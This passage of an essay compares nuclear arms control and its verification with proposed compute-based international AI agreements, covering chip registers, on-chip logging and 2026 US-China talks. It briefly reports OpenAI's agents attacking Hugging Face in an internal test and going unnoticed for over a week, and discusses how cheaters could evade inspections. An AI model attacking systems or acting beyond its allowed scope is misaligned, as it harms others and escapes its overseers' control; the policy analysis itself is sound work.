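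Unplanned events helped stop some of these incidents. If Ketov is right, a man with a signal lamp happened to be standing in the way on B-59. Leaders have also sometimes knowingly accepted the risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) quotes an account of the Cuban crisis in which the hawks among Kennedy's advisers preferred whatever was most likely to remove the missiles, "whether or not it ran a small risk of disaster". Taking such a risk once may be sensible, but taking it repeatedly is unwise, for the reason the table shows.

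Kennedy's advisers had days to reconsider, and according to AI Frontiers they later dropped many of the most dangerous options they had proposed early in the crisis. The Arms Control Association warns that AI in military command could leave less time for judgement, and that leaders under stress may trust a machine over their own reasoning. AI might also help by reducing the number of false alarms. But Petrov doubted his computer partly because the system was new and often failed. If a better system gave a false alarm only once in 100,000 days, an alarm would be as likely to be real as false even in the calm conditions of the earlier example, and the officer on duty would have much less reason to doubt it.

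## What nuclear arms control achieved and how it was checked

Governments have relied on arms control, as well as caution and luck, to avoid nuclear war. Arms control means agreeing to limit weapons or their use, with or without inspection. Its results test a hopeful version of the critics' argument, which holds that people can agree to stop whatever people cause.

### The attempt to put the bomb under international control

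Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the first attempt at international control of nuclear weapons, in 1946, for lessons about new technologies such as AI. Only the United States had atomic bombs then. The State Department asked a committee how the world might control them. Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a large public power agency, led the committee, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the advisers who drew up its plan.

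The advisers assumed that inspection would not be enough, because a state can use the same uranium for electricity or for bombs. They proposed that a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for weapons. It would spread these plants among many countries, so that no state would gain a large advantage by seizing the ones on its own soil. States could keep civilian power stations, and the Authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel that was supposed to be useless for bombs. Such fuel is impossible to make, though scientists at the time believed otherwise. The United States would keep making bombs until the Authority existed, and would hand them over in stages.

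President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan and let him change it, largely choosing him because Congress would accept him. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, but Baruch wanted swift punishment that no state could veto. His version also left much of the mining to private companies and began with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the United States gave up anything.

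Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium reserves and the secrecy of its research, and the United States asked to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan that shifted the risk to the United States, which would have to destroy all its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. The plan left each government to punish its own violators.

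Baruch fought hardest over the veto, although it was probably the least important issue. As Wallace pointed out, if a state broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the rules said. In December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Everyone understood the abstentions as a veto. According to the LessWrong forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan*, the haggling went on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

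Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had several causes, each sufficient on its own. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to hold off the larger Soviet army in Europe, and expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

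Even with better diplomacy, inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret bomb programme would also have learned where Soviet factories and bases were, which an attacker would want to know. Coe and Vaynman call this a trade-off between transparency and security in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which Zaidi and Dafoe draw on. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection can catch cheating without making the inspected country much easier to attack.

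Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American. But Stalin's opposition alone was probably enough to defeat any plan. The episode counts against the hopeful argument, because the people who could have stopped the arms race feared the other side more than they feared the bomb.

### Why later agreements were possible

Governments reached nuclear arms control agreements once they narrowed what they were trying to control. By the late 1960s they also had a stronger motive, because each superpower could destroy the other.

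| Agreement | What it did | How the parties checked it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | Linked Washington and Moscow by teleprinter | Needed no checking | Still in use, with newer equipment |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Banned all nuclear tests except underground ones | Sensors outside the other side's territory | Still in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Limited nuclear weapons to five of its members | International inspectors | Still in force, but North Korea left |
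| SALT I (1972) | Froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and on-site inspection | Ended in 2019 |
| START (1991) | Limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules | Satellites, inspection and data exchange | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | Limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads | Satellites, inspection and data exchange | Expired in February 2026 |

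During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington took about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The hotline removed that delay, and neither side had to trust the other to use it. The test ban was harder to agree on. A test in the open air spreads radioactive dust that other countries can collect, but a small underground test can look like an earthquake. To tell the two apart, the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev would accept no more than three. The treaty therefore banned only the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It greatly reduced fallout, but both countries kept testing underground.

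The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a bargain between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, but promised to pursue negotiations to end the arms race. The others gave up the right to build a bomb and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and any member can leave with three months' notice.

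Satellites eased the trade-off that had defeated Baruch. From 1960 the United States could photograph Soviet missile silos from space without asking permission, and the Soviet Union could soon do the same to American silos. In SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, both countries promised not to interfere with these satellites. But satellites could count only silos, not the warheads inside each missile. The agreement limited only launchers, so both sides fitted more warheads to each missile. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for controls on AI, says that SALT did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals but prepared the way for treaties that did. That seems fair, since SALT accustomed both governments to being watched.

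The INF Treaty went much further because Mikhail Gorbachev allowed the inspections that Stalin had refused. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for years to check what came out, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. A complete ban is also easier to check than a limit, because a single forbidden missile proves a violation. The physics of the bomb had not changed since 1946, but the Soviet leader now wanted to end the confrontation. This is the best evidence in the nuclear record for the hopeful argument. It also shows how much depends on who is in power, because the treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

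### Counting plutonium and uranium

Inspectors track fissile material to stop more states from building bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has far less power than the Authority that Oppenheimer wanted. It does not own the world's uranium, and its inspectors work like auditors. They take the stock a plant had at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what remains at the end. If the gap is larger than measurement error can explain, material may be missing.

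The IAEA uses the term "significant quantity" for the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a first bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. For low-enriched uranium, the kind most power stations use, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a state could quickly turn it into a weapon. They allow about a year for low-enriched uranium. Critics think the thresholds are too high, because the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

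Accounting works much better in small plants than in large ones. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1 per cent. The typical error is then 80 kilograms, ten times the significant quantity. If inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a theft would have to be about 3.3 times the error, or 264 kilograms, for them to be 95 per cent sure of noticing it. They therefore also use cameras and seals, and check the books more than once a year.

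An accurate audit of declared material does not reveal a plant that the state has hidden. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared at its Tuwaitha nuclear centre and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was building machines to enrich uranium, some of them in other buildings on the same site that inspectors had no routine right to enter. Inspectors found the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the Security Council gave them much wider access. Iraq had not yet produced enough material for a bomb. Many states have since accepted stricter rules, under which inspectors can visit undeclared sites and take dust samples.

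Inspectors using the new methods caught North Korea misreporting its plutonium production in 1992. North Korea had told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium only once, in 1990. Plutonium slowly produces americium as it decays, so the amount of americium in a sample shows how long ago someone separated the plutonium from used fuel. The samples indicated that North Korea had done this several times. American satellites had also photographed what looked like hidden waste stores, but North Korea refused to let inspectors visit them. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the misreporting, but other governments could not agree on a response whose consequences they were willing to accept.

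### Counting missiles and warheads

Under START and New START, Washington and Moscow told each other how many missiles, bombers and launchers they had, and where they kept them. Each missile and bomber had its own identifying number, and each side notified the other when it moved or destroyed one. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. Inspectors could choose a missile and have its nose section opened. The host covered the warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the covered objects.

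Random checks like these are much more likely to catch large violations than small ones. Suppose a country hid extra warheads on 40 of its 400 missiles, and inspectors opened ten missiles a year. They would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding a violation in the first year (1 − 0.9^10) and more than a 99 per cent chance within five years. If only four missiles carried extra warheads, the chance in the first year would be about 10 per cent. But a few extra warheads would hardly affect the balance between countries with 1,550 each, so neither had much to gain by cheating on that scale.

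These treaties left many weapons uncounted. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, and did not cover short-range weapons or warheads in storage. No treaty between the two countries required inspectors to watch warheads being dismantled.

### The results

The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,187 in January 2026, a fall of about 83 per cent. Treaties account for only part of the fall. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons by parallel announcements, without a treaty or inspections, because the Cold War was ending. Treaties helped by making the cuts in long-range weapons predictable and assuring each side that the other was making them too.

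The number of nuclear-armed states has also stayed lower than people expected. In March 1963, when there were four, President Kennedy worried that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have the weapons by the 1970s. There are now nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped by giving governments evidence that their neighbours were not building bombs, which removed one of the main reasons to build their own. Comparing today's number with Kennedy's somewhat overstates the treaty's effect, because he was describing a possibility he wanted to prevent. The United States also helped limit the spread by promising to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, and by pressing South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes.

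These agreements made the danger smaller and easier to predict, but even at their most successful they never reduced the two large arsenals below the level at which a war could kill hundreds of millions of people.

### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, with on-site inspections, as VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* notes. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) reports that this left the two largest arsenals without any caps for the first time in more than half a century.

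Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball writes that President Trump turned the offer down, while Moscow says it never received an answer. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. If there was such a deal, it ended in August without a new treaty.

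The American government wants any new agreement to include China, which New START did not cover. According to Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START*, China's arsenal has more than doubled in five years and has grown by about 100 warheads a year since 2023. The growth may have slowed, since Kristensen and Korda's estimate rose only from about 600 warheads to 620 during 2025. Britain and France have also announced increases, and France will no longer publish the size of its arsenal. The Arms Control Association says the United States, Russia and China all want to deploy more long-range weapons and to field short-range ones they regard as "more usable".

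On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first time the three countries' leaders had met as a group. They promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limits. The United States had broken off its talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and China had dropped its talks with the United States after one meeting in 2023, in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

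Kimball points out that the three countries, along with Britain and France, have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, and that it has produced no tangible results on arms control. Eurasia Review's article is therefore too generous when it welcomes the new channel because there was none in February. As of December, there were still no negotiations on limits.

It is unclear whether China has changed its position. Kang writes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China still expects the United States and Russia to make large cuts before it accepts any limits. Xi did not repeat this demand in his published statement, but one omission is weak evidence of a change. Trump said the same day that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they stopped building more.

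The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China start by agreeing to notify each other before missile launches. Russia already has such an agreement with each of the other two, and China voluntarily gave notice before it test-fired long-range missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. More ambitiously, all three could observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach. These ideas resemble the agreements of 1963 more than those of 1991, because they require little access and little sacrifice from each side. A promise to stay below 700 could still become unstable if nobody could check it.

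### Why the bomb is hard to give up

After the Shenzhen meeting Trump said that once a country has nuclear weapons, "it's very hard to not have them". *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, tries to explain why. It begins with the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can still change course, but they don't agree on how dangerous it is. By the time they agree, they have built too much around it to change course easily. In 1946 neither Truman nor Stalin was convinced that the bomb threatened everyone. By the time that view was widely accepted, armies had based their war plans on the bomb, laboratories and shipyards depended on it for income, and allies had gone without bombs of their own because they trusted an American promise to defend them.

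The article also argues that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but the worst one far more destructive. Suppose that without them there would be a 1 per cent chance each year of a world war that killed 60 million people. With them the chance falls to 0.2 per cent, but the war kills a billion. A president who serves eight years faces about an 8 per cent chance of a world war without the weapons and 1.6 per cent with them, so keeping them looks prudent. Yet average deaths rise from 600,000 to 2 million a year. Every later president faces the same choice, and most of those who would die live in other countries or have not been born.

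With these invented numbers, nuclear weapons save lives on average only if the yearly chance of nuclear war is below 0.06 per cent. For a nuclear war that killed at least 10 million people, the surveys implied a yearly risk of about 0.24 per cent according to experts and 0.05 per cent according to superforecasters, so the evidence can't show whether the real risk is below such a threshold. The article nevertheless argues that deterrence will eventually fail if people try to rely on it for ever, and that nuclear weapons therefore do more harm than good once future generations are counted. Someone who thinks that governments can keep the risk very low, or will one day no longer need the weapons, could reasonably disagree.

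Verification is another obstacle to abolition. When two countries each have 1,550 deployed warheads, either one would gain almost nothing by hiding 20 more. But if every other country had none, a government with 20 hidden warheads could threaten them all. The last cuts would therefore need far more thorough inspection than any treaty has achieved, and would bring back the problem that Oppenheimer's advisers faced in 1946.

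South Africa is the one country that has given up nuclear weapons it built itself. It secretly made six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let the IAEA check its records. The Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving Angola, so the government had less to fear from abroad. The bombs were also easier to give up than a larger power's arsenal would be, because the programme was small, no ally depended on it for protection, and most South Africans did not know it existed.

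## Whether arms control could work for AI

Nuclear inspections can be useful because every bomb needs fissile material, which is hard to make and fairly easy to detect. An agreement to limit AI would need a similar input to monitor. Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Of these, compute is the remaining candidate, because anyone can copy data and algorithms, and people can change jobs or keep quiet about their work.

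### Why compute is the best candidate

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued for governing AI through computing power in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They pointed out that large data centres are easy to detect, suppliers can refuse to sell chips to a buyer, anyone can count chips and measure their speed, and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, using machines it buys from a single Dutch company, ASML.

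A training run that takes *C* operations and lasts *t* seconds needs *C*/(*st*) chips, where *s* is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second. Suppose a run takes 10^26 operations, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of early 2023. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly what a leading chip of that time achieves in practice, the developer needs about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days. With cooling, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as nearly 40,000 American homes. A site of that size needs heavy power lines and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph.

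But chips are harder to police than plutonium. They emit no radiation, so radiation detectors at a border can't find them. They also have many lawful uses. The chips that train a dangerous model can also forecast the weather or run a chatbot, whereas a government has few innocent reasons to enrich uranium to 90 per cent.

The compute needed to train a dangerous model also falls over time, because better algorithms achieve the same performance with fewer operations. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the 32,000 chips needed would fall to about 4,000 after two years. A cheater willing to spend a year training the model would need only about 1,000.

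Counting chips can't stop a trained model from spreading. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive the size of a matchbox. Inspectors can notice a theft of plutonium because it is missing from the plant, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so an audit would show no loss. A thief would still need chips to run many copies, but an agreement based on compute has to take effect mainly before or during training.

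### How an inspection might work

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips need not be harder to check than the nuclear activities that inspectors have successfully monitored. The preparation is considerable, because engineers would have to find ways to check what chips are doing without exposing a developer's secrets, and governments would have to set up a partial inspection system early so that they could close its gaps quickly if they later wanted to.

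Inspectors would probably start with a register. Each chip would leave the factory with an identifying number, and its owner would report every sale, move and disposal, much as the United States and Russia reported their missiles under START. The register would miss smuggled chips, chips from factories outside the agreement, and many of those sold before it began. If there were 10 million advanced chips in the world and the register accounted for 99 per cent of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough for three of the 90-day training runs in the earlier example. Auditors at a large plutonium plant have the same problem, because a small percentage of the plant's plutonium can be enough for a bomb.

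A register also wouldn't show who was using a chip, since a company can rent computing power in another country. The American government tried to address this in November 2026 with a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

Next, owners would declare every data centre above a certain size. Inspectors would compare the declarations with the register, electricity records and satellite pictures. They would have a good chance of finding one large secret site, but a worse chance if a cheater spread the work over many small ones. These checks also wouldn't show what the chips at a declared site were doing.

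In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether developers are following rules on training large AI models. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a record of the model held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a log of each training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would choose chips at random, read their records and ask the developer which run each record came from. They would then repeat a short stretch of that run to check that the log was genuine.

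Because a large training run needs so many chips, inspectors could catch it by checking a small sample. If 5 per cent of the chips at a site were secretly training a forbidden model, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^60). But the method fails if the owner can tamper with the chips, and owners have long periods of unsupervised access to them. Governments may also distrust chips that transmit information about their users. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip the company sold in China.

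Inspectors could instead attach their own devices to the cables between chips. Chips that train a large model together exchange far more data than chips that serve separate customers, so the traffic gives some clue to what the chips are doing. This clue has become less reliable because developers also train models on tasks with checkable results. Much of the computing in that training goes into running the model as it attempts the tasks, and this looks a lot like serving customers.

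No single verification method is good enough, so Baker and four colleagues studied combinations in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They described six largely independent approaches: security features inside chips, two kinds of separate monitoring devices, and three methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. They thought states could eventually use these to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but many of the devices had not yet been built or thoroughly tested. Whistleblower schemes need less new technology, though an engineer in an authoritarian country would take a great risk by using one.

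Even a perfect count of chips wouldn't show whether a model was dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with nuclear inspections under the INF Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, and experts on both sides could check that measurement against an agreed standard. Researchers try to predict what a neural network will do by examining its internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods don't yet give results that all experts would accept.

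An AI treaty would therefore have to limit a quantity, such as the number of operations in a training run, and its negotiators would have to hope that this quantity roughly tracked the danger. Limits on missile launchers led both sides to fit more warheads to each missile, and AI developers would likewise have a reason to get more capability from each permitted operation.

### What the main proposals borrow

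Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have both cited the IAEA as a model for AI. OpenAI's 2023 proposal called for an international authority to inspect projects above a certain level of capability or compute, require audits and test whether they met safety standards. It didn't include an agreement between states for the inspectors to enforce. The IAEA mainly checks that states without nuclear weapons are keeping their promise not to build any, and it doesn't count American or Russian warheads. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, which have most of the compute and have not agreed with each other to limit it.

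A draft treaty published by MIRI in 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading chip of 2023. At the speed in the earlier example, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the limit, so small unmonitored groups of chips would pose little threat at first. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times the permitted amount, so companies would have to train new models on a much smaller scale than they did years ago. The draft also restricts research into more efficient algorithms, since otherwise the limit would soon become too loose. This restriction would be much harder to enforce than a limit on data centres, because a few people can do such research in an ordinary office.

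Under the INF Treaty, a single forbidden missile was proof of cheating. A ban on large training runs would also lack this advantage if companies could keep using existing models, because data centres full of chips would stay open and inspectors would have to watch what each one did. Shutting most data centres down would make cheating easier to spot, but at an enormous cost.

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" takes its name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. As Hatz describes it, member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and together restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that stayed out. The benefits give other countries a reason to join, but recipients can misuse the technology they are given. India used a Canadian research reactor and American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful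 purposes, to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974. Chip suppliers could avoid some of this risk by selling access to computers kept in their own countries, because they could cut off a customer who broke the rules.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager proposed something closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The states with the most advanced AI would stop it from spreading and agree on rules for its use. They also revived the 1946 idea of international control, while admitting that it would require states to give up much of their sovereignty and has no modern precedent. Hatz warns that schemes run by a group of advanced states could widen global inequality, a complaint that many countries already make about the nuclear treaty. Fewer terrorists and small states would get powerful AI under such a scheme, but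 it would do little to stop the United States and China from racing each other.

### The case against a nuclear model

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject all such proposals in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that no input to AI is as easy to withhold as fissile material, and that the strategic value of AI rises gradually. A slightly better AI model gives a state only a slight advantage, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even a crude one changes how other states treat it.

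Horowitz and Kahn see the nuclear system as an export cartel. A few suppliers sell nuclear materials for power stations and refuse to sell them for bombs, which works only as long as buyers can't get the materials elsewhere. Horowitz and Kahn accept that a handful of companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, but they expect this to be temporary. Smugglers have already moved large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, according to reports they cite, and export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to make their own. If freely available models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most military and criminal purposes, few states will need a large stock of the best chips anyway.

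Horowitz and Kahn overstate the contrast with nuclear weapons, though. They call plutonium and enriched uranium minerals and describe nuclear technology as dependent on scarce raw materials. But uranium ore is fairly common, and almost all plutonium comes from reactors. Most countries lack the factories to turn the ore into bomb material. Advanced chips are similar, since they are made from sand but require factories that most countries don't have. Pakistan and North Korea eventually built the nuclear factories they needed, so withholding fissile material also delayed determined governments more often than it stopped them.

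Horowitz and Kahn also write mostly about denying AI to states that want it. Under an agreement between the United States and China, by contrast, each country would let the other count its chips in return for the same right. Smuggling would still matter, but neither government would have to stop the other's chip production entirely.

AI's value increases gradually, so nothing dramatic happens when a developer crosses a limit. This makes the limit harder to choose, but it also means that a small violation gains the cheater little, just as a few extra warheads hardly mattered to countries with 1,550 each. That would no longer be true if some level of AI gave its owner a decisive and lasting advantage. Horowitz and Kahn think a breakthrough in superintelligence might do that, although they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

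Two years earlier, Afina and Lewis (2023) made a similar argument in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by Chatham House. They stressed that nuclear materials leave tiny traces that inspectors can detect, while AI is essentially software and difficult or impossible to contain. They also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and that such fears distracted attention from harms already happening. The objection about containment is right for finished models but weaker against rules on training, which, as they acknowledge, can require supercomputers.

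Both pairs of critics prefer other institutions as models. Afina and Lewis suggest staged releases and audits like those of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), together with an international scientific body like the one that assesses climate change. Horowitz and Kahn also mention the FDA, along with the UN agencies that set standards for aviation and telecommunications. These models suit AI's ordinary uses better than nuclear arms control does. But a regulator that approves products for sale might act too late to prevent a loss of control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any release that a regulator could have refused. A regulator like the FDA would also have no power over a rival state.

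AI Frontiers has since published a more optimistic argument, that the United States and China could slow AI development without waiting for technology that makes cheating impossible, by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Auditors would probably catch more cheating than any device attached to a cable, since they could read internal documents and question staff. But this access would also bring back the problem of 1946, because an auditor who sees enough to rule out a secret project also sees how the company's best models work.

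### What governments and companies have agreed

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026, does not by itself bind anyone or give inspectors anything to check.

In late September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. On 3 December the companies each agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They would also "aim" to have an independent board committee review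 their compliance by the January date.

None of these commitments limits the size of a model or forbids a company to train one. Auditors will check whether companies keep the commitments, but each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but the law punishes false financial accounts. China's developers are not part of the accord, so it can't reduce an American company's fear of losing to them.

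American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 the two governments held their first dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version in almost the same words, and neither version mentions limits on AI.

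United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that the two sides had confirmed their next exchange for 27 November, but in early December it was still unclear whether it had taken place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the week before the scheduled date. Afterwards Trump, who had previously opposed regulation, announced that they would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content or timing.

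Like the hotline of 1963, the incident channel could be useful without any inspection. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid, the first government would want to explain quickly that it had not ordered an attack. However, the two governments would have to agree on which incidents to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each would first need domestic rules requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents. A government can't report an incident it doesn't know about, and the company responsible may not know at first either. OpenAI took more than a week to notice what its own agents were doing in July.

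The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents also agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. This would be a real limit, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

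It is hard to see how countries could verify that humans, rather than software, control each other's weapons. A missile launched by software looks the same as one launched by an officer. Even when an officer must approve a strike, that approval may not mean much. In the first weeks of the war with Iran, American forces struck a target about every four minutes. An officer approving each target at that pace would be involved in the decision but would have little time to question the software's advice.

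The strictest limits on compute in force are the American export rules, which China never agreed to. In November 2026 the best chip that Chinese buyers could get with a licence was the H200, one of Nvidia's less advanced AI chips. Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s while China built up its own industry, and that he thought China was probably many years behind. Trump made the point that worries Horowitz and Kahn when he said that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". Rules like these may slow a rival, but they don't limit American development, and they give China more reason to build an independent chip industry, which would make a later agreement harder to check.

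### Political conditions

The nuclear agreements that limited the most dangerous weapons had very few parties. SALT and the INF Treaty each needed only two governments to agree. Frontier AI is similar, because the United States and China have most of the compute and the best developers, and both still depend to some extent on a few suppliers. An agreement that also covered models a year or two behind the frontier would need many more parties.

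Governments also owned the nuclear weapons they agreed to limit, while private companies own most frontier AI. Fujimoto and Benz note that these companies may give too little weight to the national interest when they compete. Private ownership complicates an agreement but doesn't rule one out. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 regularly visit privately owned chemical plants, because member governments passed laws to let them in. The United States has no comparable law for AI companies, and the accord of September 2026 doesn't create one.

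The speed of AI progress is a more serious obstacle. START took nine years to negotiate, from 1982 to 1991, and a warhead was about as destructive at the end as at the beginning. If the compute needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, a compute limit set at the start of such talks would be more than 10,000 times too loose by the end (2^13.5 ≈ 11,600). An AI agreement would therefore need a way to revise its limits without a new treaty. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for agreed limits, and point instead to Cold War confidence-building measures, which reduced risk through openness and cooperation.

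Afina and Lewis consider deep fear of nuclear war one of the main reasons for the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They probably exaggerate how well founded the worst fears were. They write that fewer than 100 nuclear weapons could destroy the conditions for human life, but Xia estimates that a war with 100 small weapons would kill about 3 per cent of humanity. Still, leaders in Washington and Moscow believed, with good reason, that a nuclear war could destroy their own countries.

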